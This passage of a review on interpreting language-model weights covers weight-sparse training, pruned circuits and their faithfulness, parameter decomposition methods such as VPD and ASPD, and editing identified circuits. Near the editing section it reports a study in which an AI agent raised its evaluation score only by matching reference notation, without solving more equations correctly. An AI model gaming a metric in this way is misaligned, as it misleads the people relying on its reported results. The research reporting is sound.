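This kind of interference would remain even if the neurons were readable, because neurons also communicate through the residual stream. The small transformer has 1,024 neurons and a stream of 256 dimensions, so the neurons' output directions must overlap. In a deeper model, a large virtual weight between two well-understood neurons could likewise be an accident of that overlap. Studies of neurons mostly avoid the problem by running the model and tracing which neurons affect each other on particular inputs. Their results show that neurons often have clear meanings,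 but not that anyone can read the connections between them from the weights alone. Measuring the helpfulness of the virtual weights between neurons would test that directly.

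## Models trained to have few connections

In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to prevent interference weights during training by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero. Leo Gao's note *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this a very straightforward way to ensure that features interact sparsely and that there are no interference weights. However, such models are very expensive to train.

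The team trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept every entry at first and gradually kept fewer over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also let only about a quarter of the units in each part of the model be active at once. They added an unrestricted table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights did not have to store these frequencies.

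Most of these models have a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, which the paper calls channels. Suppose one neuron writes to four random channels and a later neuron reads from four random channels. They would share a channel less than 1 per cent of the time. When they shared none, the virtual weight between them would be exactly zero. In a dense model, where neurons use every channel, almost no virtual weight is exactly zero.

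### Pruning a model down to one task

Even a sparse model has far too many weights to read at once, so Gao and colleagues looked for the circuit, the part of the model that performs one task. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code. Each node in a circuit is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

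Pruning gives each node a switch that, when off, fixes the node's activation at its average over the training data. An optimiser adjusts all the switches together to keep the loss on the task low while leaving as few nodes on as possible. The researchers usually stopped at a loss of 0.15 nats, or a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct answer.

### Closing a quotation mark

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works as follows:

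1. The embedding marks an opening double quote in channel 207 of the residual stream and an opening single quote in channel 205.
2. In the first MLP layer, neuron 863 reads channel 207 and detects double quotes. Neuron 2790 reads channel 205 and detects single quotes.
3. Both neurons write to channels 985 and 460. Channel 985 becomes positive for either type of quote, so it shows where a string opened. Channel 460 becomes positive for double quotes and negative for single ones, so it shows which type it was.
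4. An attention head in layer 10 uses channel 985 for its keys and channel 460 for its values. Its query is the same everywhere, so the head attends to the opening quote and ignores the tokens in between. It copies the quote's type to the current position, where the unembedding turns it into the right closing mark.

Of the nine edges, two lead into the neurons, four lead out of them, one leads into the key, one into the value, and one out of the head. The researchers also checked the claim that the query is constant. Replacing the query with a fixed number across the whole training distribution raised the loss by only 0.000026 nats per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147.

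The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The other 32 may matter on other text. Gao and colleagues found that some of the circuit's nodes, but not all, keep exactly the same meaning across the whole training distribution. They are optimistic that someone could find this circuit without data from the task, because there are so few edges to follow.

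### A failure predicted from the circuit

A second circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one closing bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. An attention head in layer 2 detects opening brackets. It attends almost equally to every token, so it computes the average number of opening brackets per token, which it writes to channel 1249. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold to this average, and the model predicts two closing brackets if the average is above it.

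An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.07. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens has an average of 0.1, and a flat list with one has 0.05, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average also drops to 0.05, and the model should wrongly close only one bracket. An unmatched bracket earlier in the text should make the model wrongly close two brackets for a flat list, because it raises the average to 0.1.

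Gao and colleagues found both failures. When they put a stray opening bracket in a comment above a flat list, the model closed the list with two brackets. When they lengthened a nested list, the intact model began to close it with only one bracket, and this error closely tracked the activation of channel 1249. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This is good evidence for prediction, the first of the three promises, because the researchers used a circuit to work out how the model would fail on a kind of input they had not used to find that circuit.

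Pruning left redundant parts in the circuit, which the researchers removed by hand, rescaling two activations to compensate. The six channels in their account have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out have another 1,217. They think this circuit would be difficult to trace without data from the task. They examined only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, was only partly interpretable.

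### Smaller circuits, less capable models

Averaged over the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same training loss. The researchers then tested whether the circuits were sufficient and necessary. A circuit is sufficient if the task loss stays low when every other node is fixed at its average, which is the condition pruning optimises for. It is necessary if fixing only the circuit's own nodes ruins performance. The circuits met both conditions. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the quotation circuit is both sufficient and necessary, and that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

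Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting text. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts text better, which suggests that scale could help. The models in the main comparison had between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights, and Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions.

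Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, in training and in use. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered zeros keep it from using them. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to train leading models this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, and to search larger models for the patterns they find in it.

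### Connecting sparse models to dense ones

To apply findings from sparse models to models already in use, researchers need a way to translate between the two. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, adding "bridges" before every attention and MLP layer to convert each model's activations into the other's. The training rewarded right predictions even when a computation started in one model and finished in the other.

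They tried this with two four-layer models. In the sparse one, they found a channel that represents the type of quotation mark, as in the circuit above. They changed its activation on a double-quoted string to what it would be for a single-quoted one, and used the bridge to make the matching change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments are preliminary, and because they changed activations, they do not show which of the dense model's weights to edit.

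In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a dense weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones, instead of training a second model. Each unit between the two matrices reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and researchers can ablate it like any other node. Fitting the matrices took less than 1 per cent of the data that transcoders and similar replacements need to reach the same loss. The resulting circuits usually had fewer active connections, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. The team replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small at once, but had to retrain the nonzero values to stop errors from accumulating. In the larger models, they replaced only one matrix at a time.

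### When a pruned circuit misstates the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on two-layer models trained on simple English stories. As in the original experiment, the sparse models' circuits looked interpretable, and on two of three tasks they were smaller than a dense model's. But Drori showed that pruning can produce circuits the model does not use.

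Drori tested pruning on a nonsensical task. In the original task, the model completes sentences such as "when mia was at the park," with the right pronoun, in this case "she". Drori changed the correct answer to "when" for female names and "is" for male ones. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95 per cent accuracy. The original task needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsensical one was only a little harder.

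Pruning can cause this by removing one of two effects that cancel. Suppose that after a male name, one node adds 3 to the logit of "is" and another subtracts 3. The intact model then has no preference for "is". If pruning keeps only the first node, the circuit predicts "is" strongly. That node and its weights are part of the intact model, but the circuit's preference for "is" comes from removing the second node.

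Drori also points to earlier studies of vision models, in which networks with random weights performed well under the right mask. Choosing a mask is a kind of training. There are about 2 × 10^57 ways to pick 30 nodes out of 1,000, so an optimiser that searches them for low loss may find a set that works even if the network has learned nothing.

A commenter on Drori's post replied that you can find a usable screw by searching through enough random pieces of metal, but that doesn't mean looking at a screw tells you nothing about its purpose. This is a fair objection to dismissing every pruned circuit. But an auditor needs to know whether the model itself uses the mechanism, and a low task loss does not establish that.

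Three further tests compared pruned circuits with the intact models. In one pronoun circuit, an attention head attended strongly to the name in the intact model but equally to every token after pruning. The pruned circuit still worked because it kept only value channels that respond to names, so it left out an important step of the intact model's computation. In other circuits, pruning changed what nodes responded to. One node responded to male names in the intact model and to female names after pruning.

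The last test used sentences in which the right pronoun refers to the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the sentences used for pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On new sentences where both people had the same gender, the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, but many of the circuits gave it almost none. Anyone relying on one of those circuits would have mispredicted the model's behaviour on the new sentences, even though the circuit was small and accurate on the kind used for pruning.

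Layer normalisation helps pruning find such circuits. Suppose 100 nodes each add the same small amount to the correct token's score and pruning keeps ten of them. Their total is a tenth as large, but if the whole residual stream has shrunk in proportion, normalisation scales it back up. When Drori fixed the scaling at the intact model's values, pruning had to keep much larger circuits to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better in one sparse model but worse in another, so this correction is not enough.

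These results don't refute the two circuits described earlier. Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their averages, but later suggested that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, though, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. The nesting circuit has the strongest support, since it correctly predicted errors in the intact model. Drori's criticism concerns the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile.

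Gao and colleagues had acknowledged part of the problem. They wrote that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standard of causal scrubbing, which replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with its value on other inputs instead of a constant average. They had found this standard much harder to meet. They also argued that fixing nodes at their averages should usually hurt performance, and so was unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. But the nonsense task shows that ablation can create performance, at least when it sets nodes to zero. Another commenter proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which discarded nodes to ablate. Nobody has yet checked whether sparse models still have much smaller circuits when the circuits have to pass a test of faithfulness.

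Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, used stricter pruning to find circuits in image classifiers. The circuits had to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, and normalisation could not help them by scaling activations up. Zhang removed 70 or 90 per cent of a dense model's weights after training and then retrained the rest. The remaining weights fell into more clearly separated groups, but the circuits were slightly larger than in the dense model, where a circuit for one class of image contained about 15 per cent of the nodes.

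The sparse circuits did look three to nine times smaller when counted in weights, but only because the models had fewer weights everywhere. Gao and colleagues also counted edges, so part of the sixteenfold difference they report may have the same cause. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse language models, but did not apply the stricter conditions. Zhang also removed weights from a finished model, while Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity during training, when the model's computation could still adapt to it.

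### Describing single weights

A circuit describes what a weight does for one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short description can capture when a weight matters across all of a model's training text. They removed one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, so they did not need to search over masks.

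The researchers first find the tokens where removing the weight changes the model's predictions most. They give the passages containing these tokens to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". Each function returns true or false at every position in a text. The researchers score it by restoring the weight only where the function is true, and then only where it is false.

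Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010 nats. If the rise is 0.0001 when the weight is kept only where the function is true, those positions recover 90 per cent of the effect. If the rise is 0.0008 when the weight is kept only where the function is false, those positions recover 20 per cent. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. A weight passes if its best function scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all positions.

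Random functions score at most about 0.5, which provides a baseline. For example, a function that is true at a random 40 per cent of positions recovers about 40 per cent of the effect, and the remaining positions recover 60 per cent, so it scores 0.4. With 100 candidates, some may fit the original text by luck, so the researchers also scored the best function on text that the language model had not seen. Their strictest test used ten further samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

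They applied this to nonzero weights in the MLP layers of four models. Two were sparse, one from Gao and colleagues and one from Drori. The others were a dense model that Drori trained on the same stories and Pythia-70m, a small dense language model:

| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
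| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31 per cent. An earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17 to 35 per cent against 5 to 9 per cent for dense models, which matches the single test on new text. The rates changed by up to 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the descriptions, so the difference between sparse and dense models is more informative than any single figure. That difference persisted with all four language models the researchers tried. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the strictest test.

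The method also gives some independent support for the quotation circuit. On ordinary Python code, not only on the original task, the weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99 and the one from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scored 0.98. But another of neuron 863's input weights scored 0. The method can also separate roles that a neuron's activation combines. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech such as "whispered". Some of its input weights raise its activation on these verbs, while others lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed".

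Most weights still fail the strictest test, perhaps partly because the descriptions are simple. They mention nearby tokens and cannot express, for example, whether a phrase refers to a person. One weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when its description could mention only the current token, but 0.83 when it could also mention the eight tokens before it.

Even a successful description only identifies when a weight matters, without explaining what it computes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also took their new text from the same kind of source as the original text, so they do not know whether the descriptions hold for other kinds of input.

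## Splitting a trained model's weights into components

Sparse training gives readable weights only in models built for the purpose. Parameter decomposition starts from an ordinary trained model and writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler ones. The most developed version is adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to a small language model in 2026. It looks for components that meet the four conditions introduced earlier: they add up to the original weights, few matter on any one input, removing any combination of the others leaves the output the same, and each is simple.

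### Rank-one components

Each component in VPD is a rank-one matrix, the product of a column vector and a row vector. It measures how far its input points in one direction and writes that amount along another. Bushnaq and colleagues call these subcomponents and keep "component" for groups of them, but they rarely needed the groups.

The example of virtual weights in the first section used an output matrix with the columns (2, 1) and (0, 3). There are many ways to split it into two rank-one components, including these:

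| | First component | Second component | Components that matter if only neuron 1 fires | Components that matter if both fire equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split 1 | Reads (1, 0), writes (2, 1) | Reads (0, 1), writes (0, 3) | 1 | 2 |
| Split 2 | Reads (1, 1), writes (1, 2) | Reads (1, −1), writes (1, −1) | 2 | 1 |

Both splits add up to the same matrix, so the weights alone give no reason to prefer one. Split 1 is more economical if the neurons usually fire separately, and split 2 if they usually fire together. VPD has to run the model on text to choose between them, so it is not static weight analysis, even though its results describe the weights.

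A matrix can be split into more components than it has rows or columns, so each feature in superposition can have its own component. VPD keeps any difference between the original weights and the sum of the components in a leftover matrix, which training makes as small as possible.

### Causal importance

VPD trains a second neural network alongside the components to estimate each component's causal importance at each token position from the model's activations. Causal importance is a number between 0 and 1, the lowest level to which the component can be scaled down without changing the model's output. A component with an importance of 1 has to stay fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be set anywhere from off to fully on.

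At each training step, VPD picks a permitted level for every component. It picks some of the levels at random. For the rest, an optimiser searches for the permitted levels that damage the output most, which is the adversarial part of the method. VPD then rebuilds the weight matrices at those levels, runs the model and penalises the KL divergence from the original output. It also penalises high importance so that few components count as important.

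Every permitted combination of removals has to preserve the output, because a test that removes all the unimportant components at once can miss components that cancel each other out. Removing two that cancel leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important. Drori's pruning didn't have this requirement, so it could keep just one.

A rank-one matrix can still combine two unrelated functions. Splitting it in two would not reduce the total importance, since one component that matters at 1,000 positions counts the same as two that matter at 500 each. VPD therefore adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than the number of positions where a component matters. In this example, splitting the component lowers the penalty, before scaling, from about 9,970 to 8,970. Bushnaq and colleagues chose the formula largely by trial and error, and say that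 the field lacks a general measure of how simple a component is.

### The lookup table

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to show why matching the model's outputs is not enough. For each input in a dataset, someone could invent a component that produces the model's exact output, and mark it as important only for that input. Every explanation would then involve a single component. But the components would be a table of memorised answers, which anyone could construct without examining the model's weights.

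Suppose a network multiplies its input by 3 and the dataset has three inputs. The lookup table could have three components, each with a weight of 3, and a leftover of −6, which keeps the total at 3. On each input, the component for that input gives the right answer by itself. But the other two are treated as unimportant on that input, so VPD may turn them half on and switch the leftover off. The total weight is then 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6, and the output is twice what it should be. A single component with a weight of 3 that matters on every input passes the same test.

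The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the model's output on one input and a second set explains it on another, the two sets together should be enough for the model to work on both inputs. Otherwise, an auditor could correctly explain the output on each of a million prompts and still be unable to combine those explanations into an account of the model.

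### A four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters, 28 million of them outside the embedding. They split 24 matrices and left the embedding and unembedding whole. They report using about 13 billion tokens of text for the decomposition, a quarter of the amount used to train the model.

VPD had room for 38,912 components, but only 9,972 had an average importance above one in a million. On average, 205 of them mattered at each token position. A language model then labelled the components from examples of when they mattered. One responds to forms of the verb "to be", and another to conjunctions such as "and" and "but". Some have no clear pattern.

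The researchers measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on the components without the leftover:

| Components in use | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant components at random levels | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

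The last column shows what share of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss. Loss falls slowly late in training, so even a rise of 0.01 nats corresponds to losing almost a fifth of the training compute. With only the components that have some importance, the model predicts text about as well as the original did after 12 per cent of its training. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the correct tokens is about a fifth lower than the fully trained original's.

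The 205 components therefore account for most of what the model predicts, but they omit much of what it learned in the later part of training. The only comparable figure Bushnaq and colleagues know of is 10 per cent, for a sparse autoencoder that replaced one layer of GPT-4. The two models differ too much in size for this comparison to show which method is better.

### Searching for damaging combinations

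The strictest test is to search for levels that damage the output as much as possible, while changing only components that VPD considers unimportant. The result depends on how long the optimiser searches:

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

The vocabulary has 50,277 tokens, so a model that gave them all equal probability would be at most 10.8 nats from the original. After 160 steps, the damaged model is much further away than that, because it gives almost no probability to tokens to which the original gives high probability. The claim behind VPD that the output does not depend on the unimportant components therefore holds under a short search but fails badly under a longer one.

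The same kind of search can expose an incomplete explanation of a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59 per cent. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of components that could make this prediction, without testing the set adversarially, and found six. Some carry the information that the princess is female, and the others detect the verb "lost" and promote a pronoun. With only these six on, the probability of "her" rises to 90 per cent. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

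However, choosing the other components' levels adversarially reduces the probability of "her" to below 0.05 per cent. The six components can produce the word but cannot suppress the computations that favour other words. When the researchers included the adversarial search in the pruning, the set grew to 150 components, which they did not try to understand fully. The small set looked convincing partly because it predicted "her" more confidently than the intact model does.

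### How much robustness an explanation needs

Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should have to survive every possible search for removals that change the output. A model with many circuits in superposition gets a little interference from each circuit it is not using. Suppose 100 unused circuits each add either 0.1 or −0.1 to a logit. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in either direction. But if half are positive and the search removes all the negative ones, the total is 5. The output changes even though the model was not using any of these circuits.

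They try to rule out this kind of failure by making the optimiser use the same settings for a whole batch of text. Settings that exploit the noise on one input should have little effect on the others. The table above comes from a batch of 128 sequences, so noise on individual inputs is unlikely to explain all the damage. They also suspect much more robust decompositions are possible, because the search method they used during training is fairly crude.

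They haven't settled how much robustness is enough, but suggest asking which components someone would realistically remove. A researcher who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the components that matter for biology. That combination is unlikely to match the random noise on some unrelated input, so a decomposition could be good enough for this edit and still fail under a long adversarial search.

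This standard suits editing, because the researcher knows which components will be removed and can test the result. It suits an auditor less well if they want to merge many small explanations into one complete account, because a very large number of combinations would have to work. Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough for this.

### What an attribution graph leaves out

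Bushnaq and colleagues trace a prediction by drawing an attribution graph, whose lines show how strongly each component influenced later ones on a particular prompt. They acknowledge that the graph does not explain the computation, because nobody could calculate the model's output from it alone. It shows how strongly one component influenced another, but not the function that connects them.

For example, in the contrast detector, an attribution graph for the input (5, 2) would show the left pixel raising the output and the right pixel lowering it, both through neuron A. This is correct for that image, but it does not reveal that the network computes an absolute difference. Someone who applied the same graph to (2, 5) would predict an output of −3 instead of 3.

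The strengths can also be wrong, because the researchers estimate them from gradients, which measure the effect of a very small change. If an attention head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change has almost no effect, even though removing the component responsible could have a large effect.

A full explanation would describe how components combine inside each neuron's nonlinearity. Bushnaq and colleagues have studied this only in a preliminary way, and their results suggest that the combinations may be simpler than the worst case. VPD also minimises the number and complexity of the weights in use, which they describe as only a proxy for finding the simplest account of the computation.

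### Comparison with transcoders

In the main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once, either with transcoders or with VPD's important components. VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active units. But the test favoured VPD because it measured the model's final output. VPD was trained on that output, while the transcoders were trained to imitate each layer separately.

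They therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well, and VPD's advantage disappeared. The results then depended on what each replacement layer received as input. It could receive the original model's activations or activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements:

| | Rise in loss with original activations | Rise in loss with accumulated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
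| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The best transcoders predicted text better than VPD under the conditions they trained in but did much worse under the other conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of copying what each MLP layer does. VPD's stability across conditions is good evidence that its components stay closer to the original computation.

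VPD also largely avoids feature splitting, in which a larger transcoder divides one feature into several narrower ones. When the researchers increased the transcoder features per layer from about 4,000 to 32,000, 57 per cent of the features in the smaller version had more than one match in the larger one. When they increased VPD's capacity eightfold, 2.7 per cent of its components had more than one match, and the number of components in use hardly changed.

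VPD finds different components each time it runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each component with the most similar one in another run and scored how similar their directions were, with 1 meaning identical. The average score was about 0.5 for the directions that components read and write, compared with 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, two auditors could list different components for the same model, and the difference would not prove that either had made a mistake.

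### Decomposing only part of the behaviour

VPD had two predecessors, both from 2025. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) split a network into components, each as large as the network, and kept the most influential ones for each batch of inputs. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) introduced rank-one components and learned causal importance, but tested only random removals. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without VPD's adversarial search, supposedly unimportant components could make the output worse than random.

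In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) extended SPD to transformers. They trained a two-layer model to find an earlier copy of the current token and predict the token that had followed it. SPD recovered the expected two steps, with one component in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth, which must represent any of 128 tokens. They also decomposed GPT-2 small, using only two sentences about athletes as data.

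Using so little data leaves most of the decomposition undetermined. In the earlier two-neuron example, if neuron 2 never fires, a component can have any weight on it without affecting the results. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) address this in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* by using ordinary text alongside the inputs they want to explain. A small set of components has to reproduce the output on the chosen inputs, while a catch-all matrix containing the rest of the weights stays fully on for other text.

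They used this to extract the components that process CSS, the language for styling web pages, from the same four-layer model. It took about 7 per cent of the computation of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 components. With only these components, the model's predictions on CSS stayed fairly close to the original's, at a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats. On every other language tested, the divergence was at least 2 nats. However, a targeted decomposition divides the model differently from the full one. For two short Python prompts, a targeted decomposition needed 77 components and the full one used 1,708, partly because components that always act together on the chosen inputs can merge.

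Vigouroux and Sharkey also point out a gap in the four conditions. If a model has two mechanisms that can each produce the right output alone, VPD can mark only one as important. Removing the other doesn't change the output, so the decomposition passes the adversarial test even though it leaves out a working mechanism. They confirmed this in a toy model whose two attention layers had both learned to copy the same token, and found preliminary signs of it in the CSS decomposition. The full method has the same weakness. An auditor could therefore miss a mechanism that keeps a behaviour working after someone removes the one VPD marked.

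### A method for Qwen-3-8B

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), a method for larger models. It uses a sparse encoder, which represents the residual stream as a few active features, instead of a separate estimate of causal importance. Each feature switches on one weight component. The features must reconstruct the residual stream, and the components they switch on must reconstruct the weight matrix's output. The training signal comes from the matrix itself, so, unlike in VPD, it does not have to pass back through all the later layers.

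Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models. In Qwen-3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, they chose an attention output matrix in layer 17 and split it into 36,864 components, with 32 active per token on average. They also converted a transcoder into weight components. In the intruder test below, a language model sees four passages that activate a component and one that activates a different component, and has to find the odd one out. The last column shows how well the meaning of a component matches the feature it affects most:

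| Method | Intruder test (chance is 0.20) | Overlap in tokens between components | Match in meaning (chance is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Converted transcoder | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| VPD | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |

ASPD's components are much easier to interpret than VPD's, but no easier than the transcoder's. ASPD did better than both when the researchers tried to change one feature by deleting components from the matrix. With ASPD, the share of the total change that fell on the intended feature was 6.7 times as large as when they deleted random components, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder and 0.9 times for VPD. But ASPD's share was still only about 5 per cent.

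VPD's poor scores may partly reflect its settings, since Bushnaq and colleagues say that several of them need careful tuning for each model. Cao and colleagues tried adjusting the sparsity automatically, but this did not help. Yan and colleagues, who developed the sparse factorisation described in the previous section, used VPD to replace single matrices in pretrained models. The original version did not reproduce the models' behaviour closely enough for their comparison of circuits. Nobody has yet shown that VPD works well on a model with billions of parameters.

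ASPD drops two of VPD's four conditions. Its components do not have to add up to the original matrix, and the output does not have to be preserved when any combination of unimportant components is removed. Cao and colleagues left them out because they gave mixed results in VPD and made the converted transcoder worse. On Qwen-3-8B, requiring the components to add up to the weights lowered the transcoder's intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36, and requiring robustness to random removals lowered it to 0.22. They still think the robustness condition is valuable, because it makes components independent and prevents feature splitting, but leave it to future work.

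Without the first condition, an auditor cannot use the components to account for all the weights in the matrix. Without the second, explanations of separate inputs may not combine. The method has a further limitation for the matrix in Qwen-3-8B. The encoder reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it, so the method has to run the matrix before it can determine which components are active.

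## Changing behaviour by editing an identified circuit

To test whether knowing a circuit helps them change a behaviour, researchers can edit the circuit's weights and check the result. A good edit must produce the intended behaviour, including on inputs worded differently from those the researchers tried, and leave other behaviour unchanged. It should also have some advantage over ordinary fine-tuning, such as causing fewer side effects, needing less data or lasting longer.

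The edit should also do better than random edits of the same size, since a large enough change almost anywhere can alter a model's behaviour. Cao and colleagues made this comparison when they deleted weight components, because deleting a component with a larger norm is a stronger edit.

An edit can also raise a model's score without making the intended change. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent edit a small mathematics model to improve its solutions to differential equations. The agent's score, which measured how closely each written solution matched a reference, rose by 24 to 32 per cent on second-order equations. But when the researchers substituted the solutions back into the equations, they found that the share of correct solutions had not increased. The edits had only brought the model's notation closer to that of the references.

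### Turning emoticons into surprised faces

Bushnaq and colleagues tried a manual edit on the four-layer language model they had decomposed with VPD. They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that it would predict "o" after ":" instead of ")" or "(". The edit had to affect colons only where the model expects an emoticon, because colons also appear in ordinary sentences.

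They found six components in the output matrix of the third MLP layer (numbered 2, counting from zero) that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly at all elsewhere, even on the same characters. They edited one of them, keeping its read direction V and replacing its write direction U with one that promotes "o":

W′ = W − (U + α u/‖u‖) Vᵀ

Here W is the original matrix, u is the row of the unembedding matrix for "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit has a minus sign because this component's reading is negative when it responds to an emoticon. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the edited component writes −2 × −3 = 6 units in the direction of "o", which raises the logit for "o". On a colon in an ordinary sentence, the reading is close to zero, so the component writes almost nothing.

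The KL divergence between the original and edited models measured side effects on two sets of tokens. The first set contains the 20 tokens before and after each place where the component matters. The second contains tokens from the whole dataset, except those where the component matters.

For comparison, they fine-tuned the same matrix with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method that keeps a matrix fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to it. They trained LoRAs on either 10 or 947 examples, each an emoticon with the 20 tokens on either side. The training rewarded "o" after the first character and penalised any change to the model's other predictions.

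The manual edit made "o" much more likely, as intended. When trained on 10 examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit between producing "o" and disturbing the surrounding text, but a worse trade-off across the whole dataset. When trained on 947 examples, LoRA was better on both.

The researchers correctly predicted the main effect of their edit, but fine-tuning worked better once it had enough data. They call the example "cherry picked" because they chose emoticons after noticing that the model had a few components used almost only for them. A behaviour whose components are also used for other behaviours would be harder to edit without side effects.

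The comparison with LoRA could be improved. This was the first interpretable edit the researchers tried, and its new write direction may disturb the layer after the edited one. They suggest choosing a direction that avoids this, or training a LoRA restricted to the read or write directions of chosen components. The LoRA in the comparison also relied on the decomposition, because the researchers used the component to find its training examples. They think edits like theirs could be useful when labelled examples are scarce or when someone needs to understand the edit.

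### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

The best-known earlier attempt to edit a located mechanism was ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022), which changes a fact in a language model by making a rank-one change to the output matrix of one MLP layer. Meng and colleagues chose the layer using causal tracing, which *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes with the example of the Space Needle in Seattle.

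When a prompt ends by asking which city the Space Needle is in, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3 per cent. Adding random noise to the embeddings of the tower's name lowers this to 0.1 per cent. Causal tracing then copies activations from the undisturbed run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time. If copying the activations from some layers restores the probability of "Seattle", those layers carry information about the fact. On average, copying restored the most probability in early to middle layers, so by default ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J's 28 layers.

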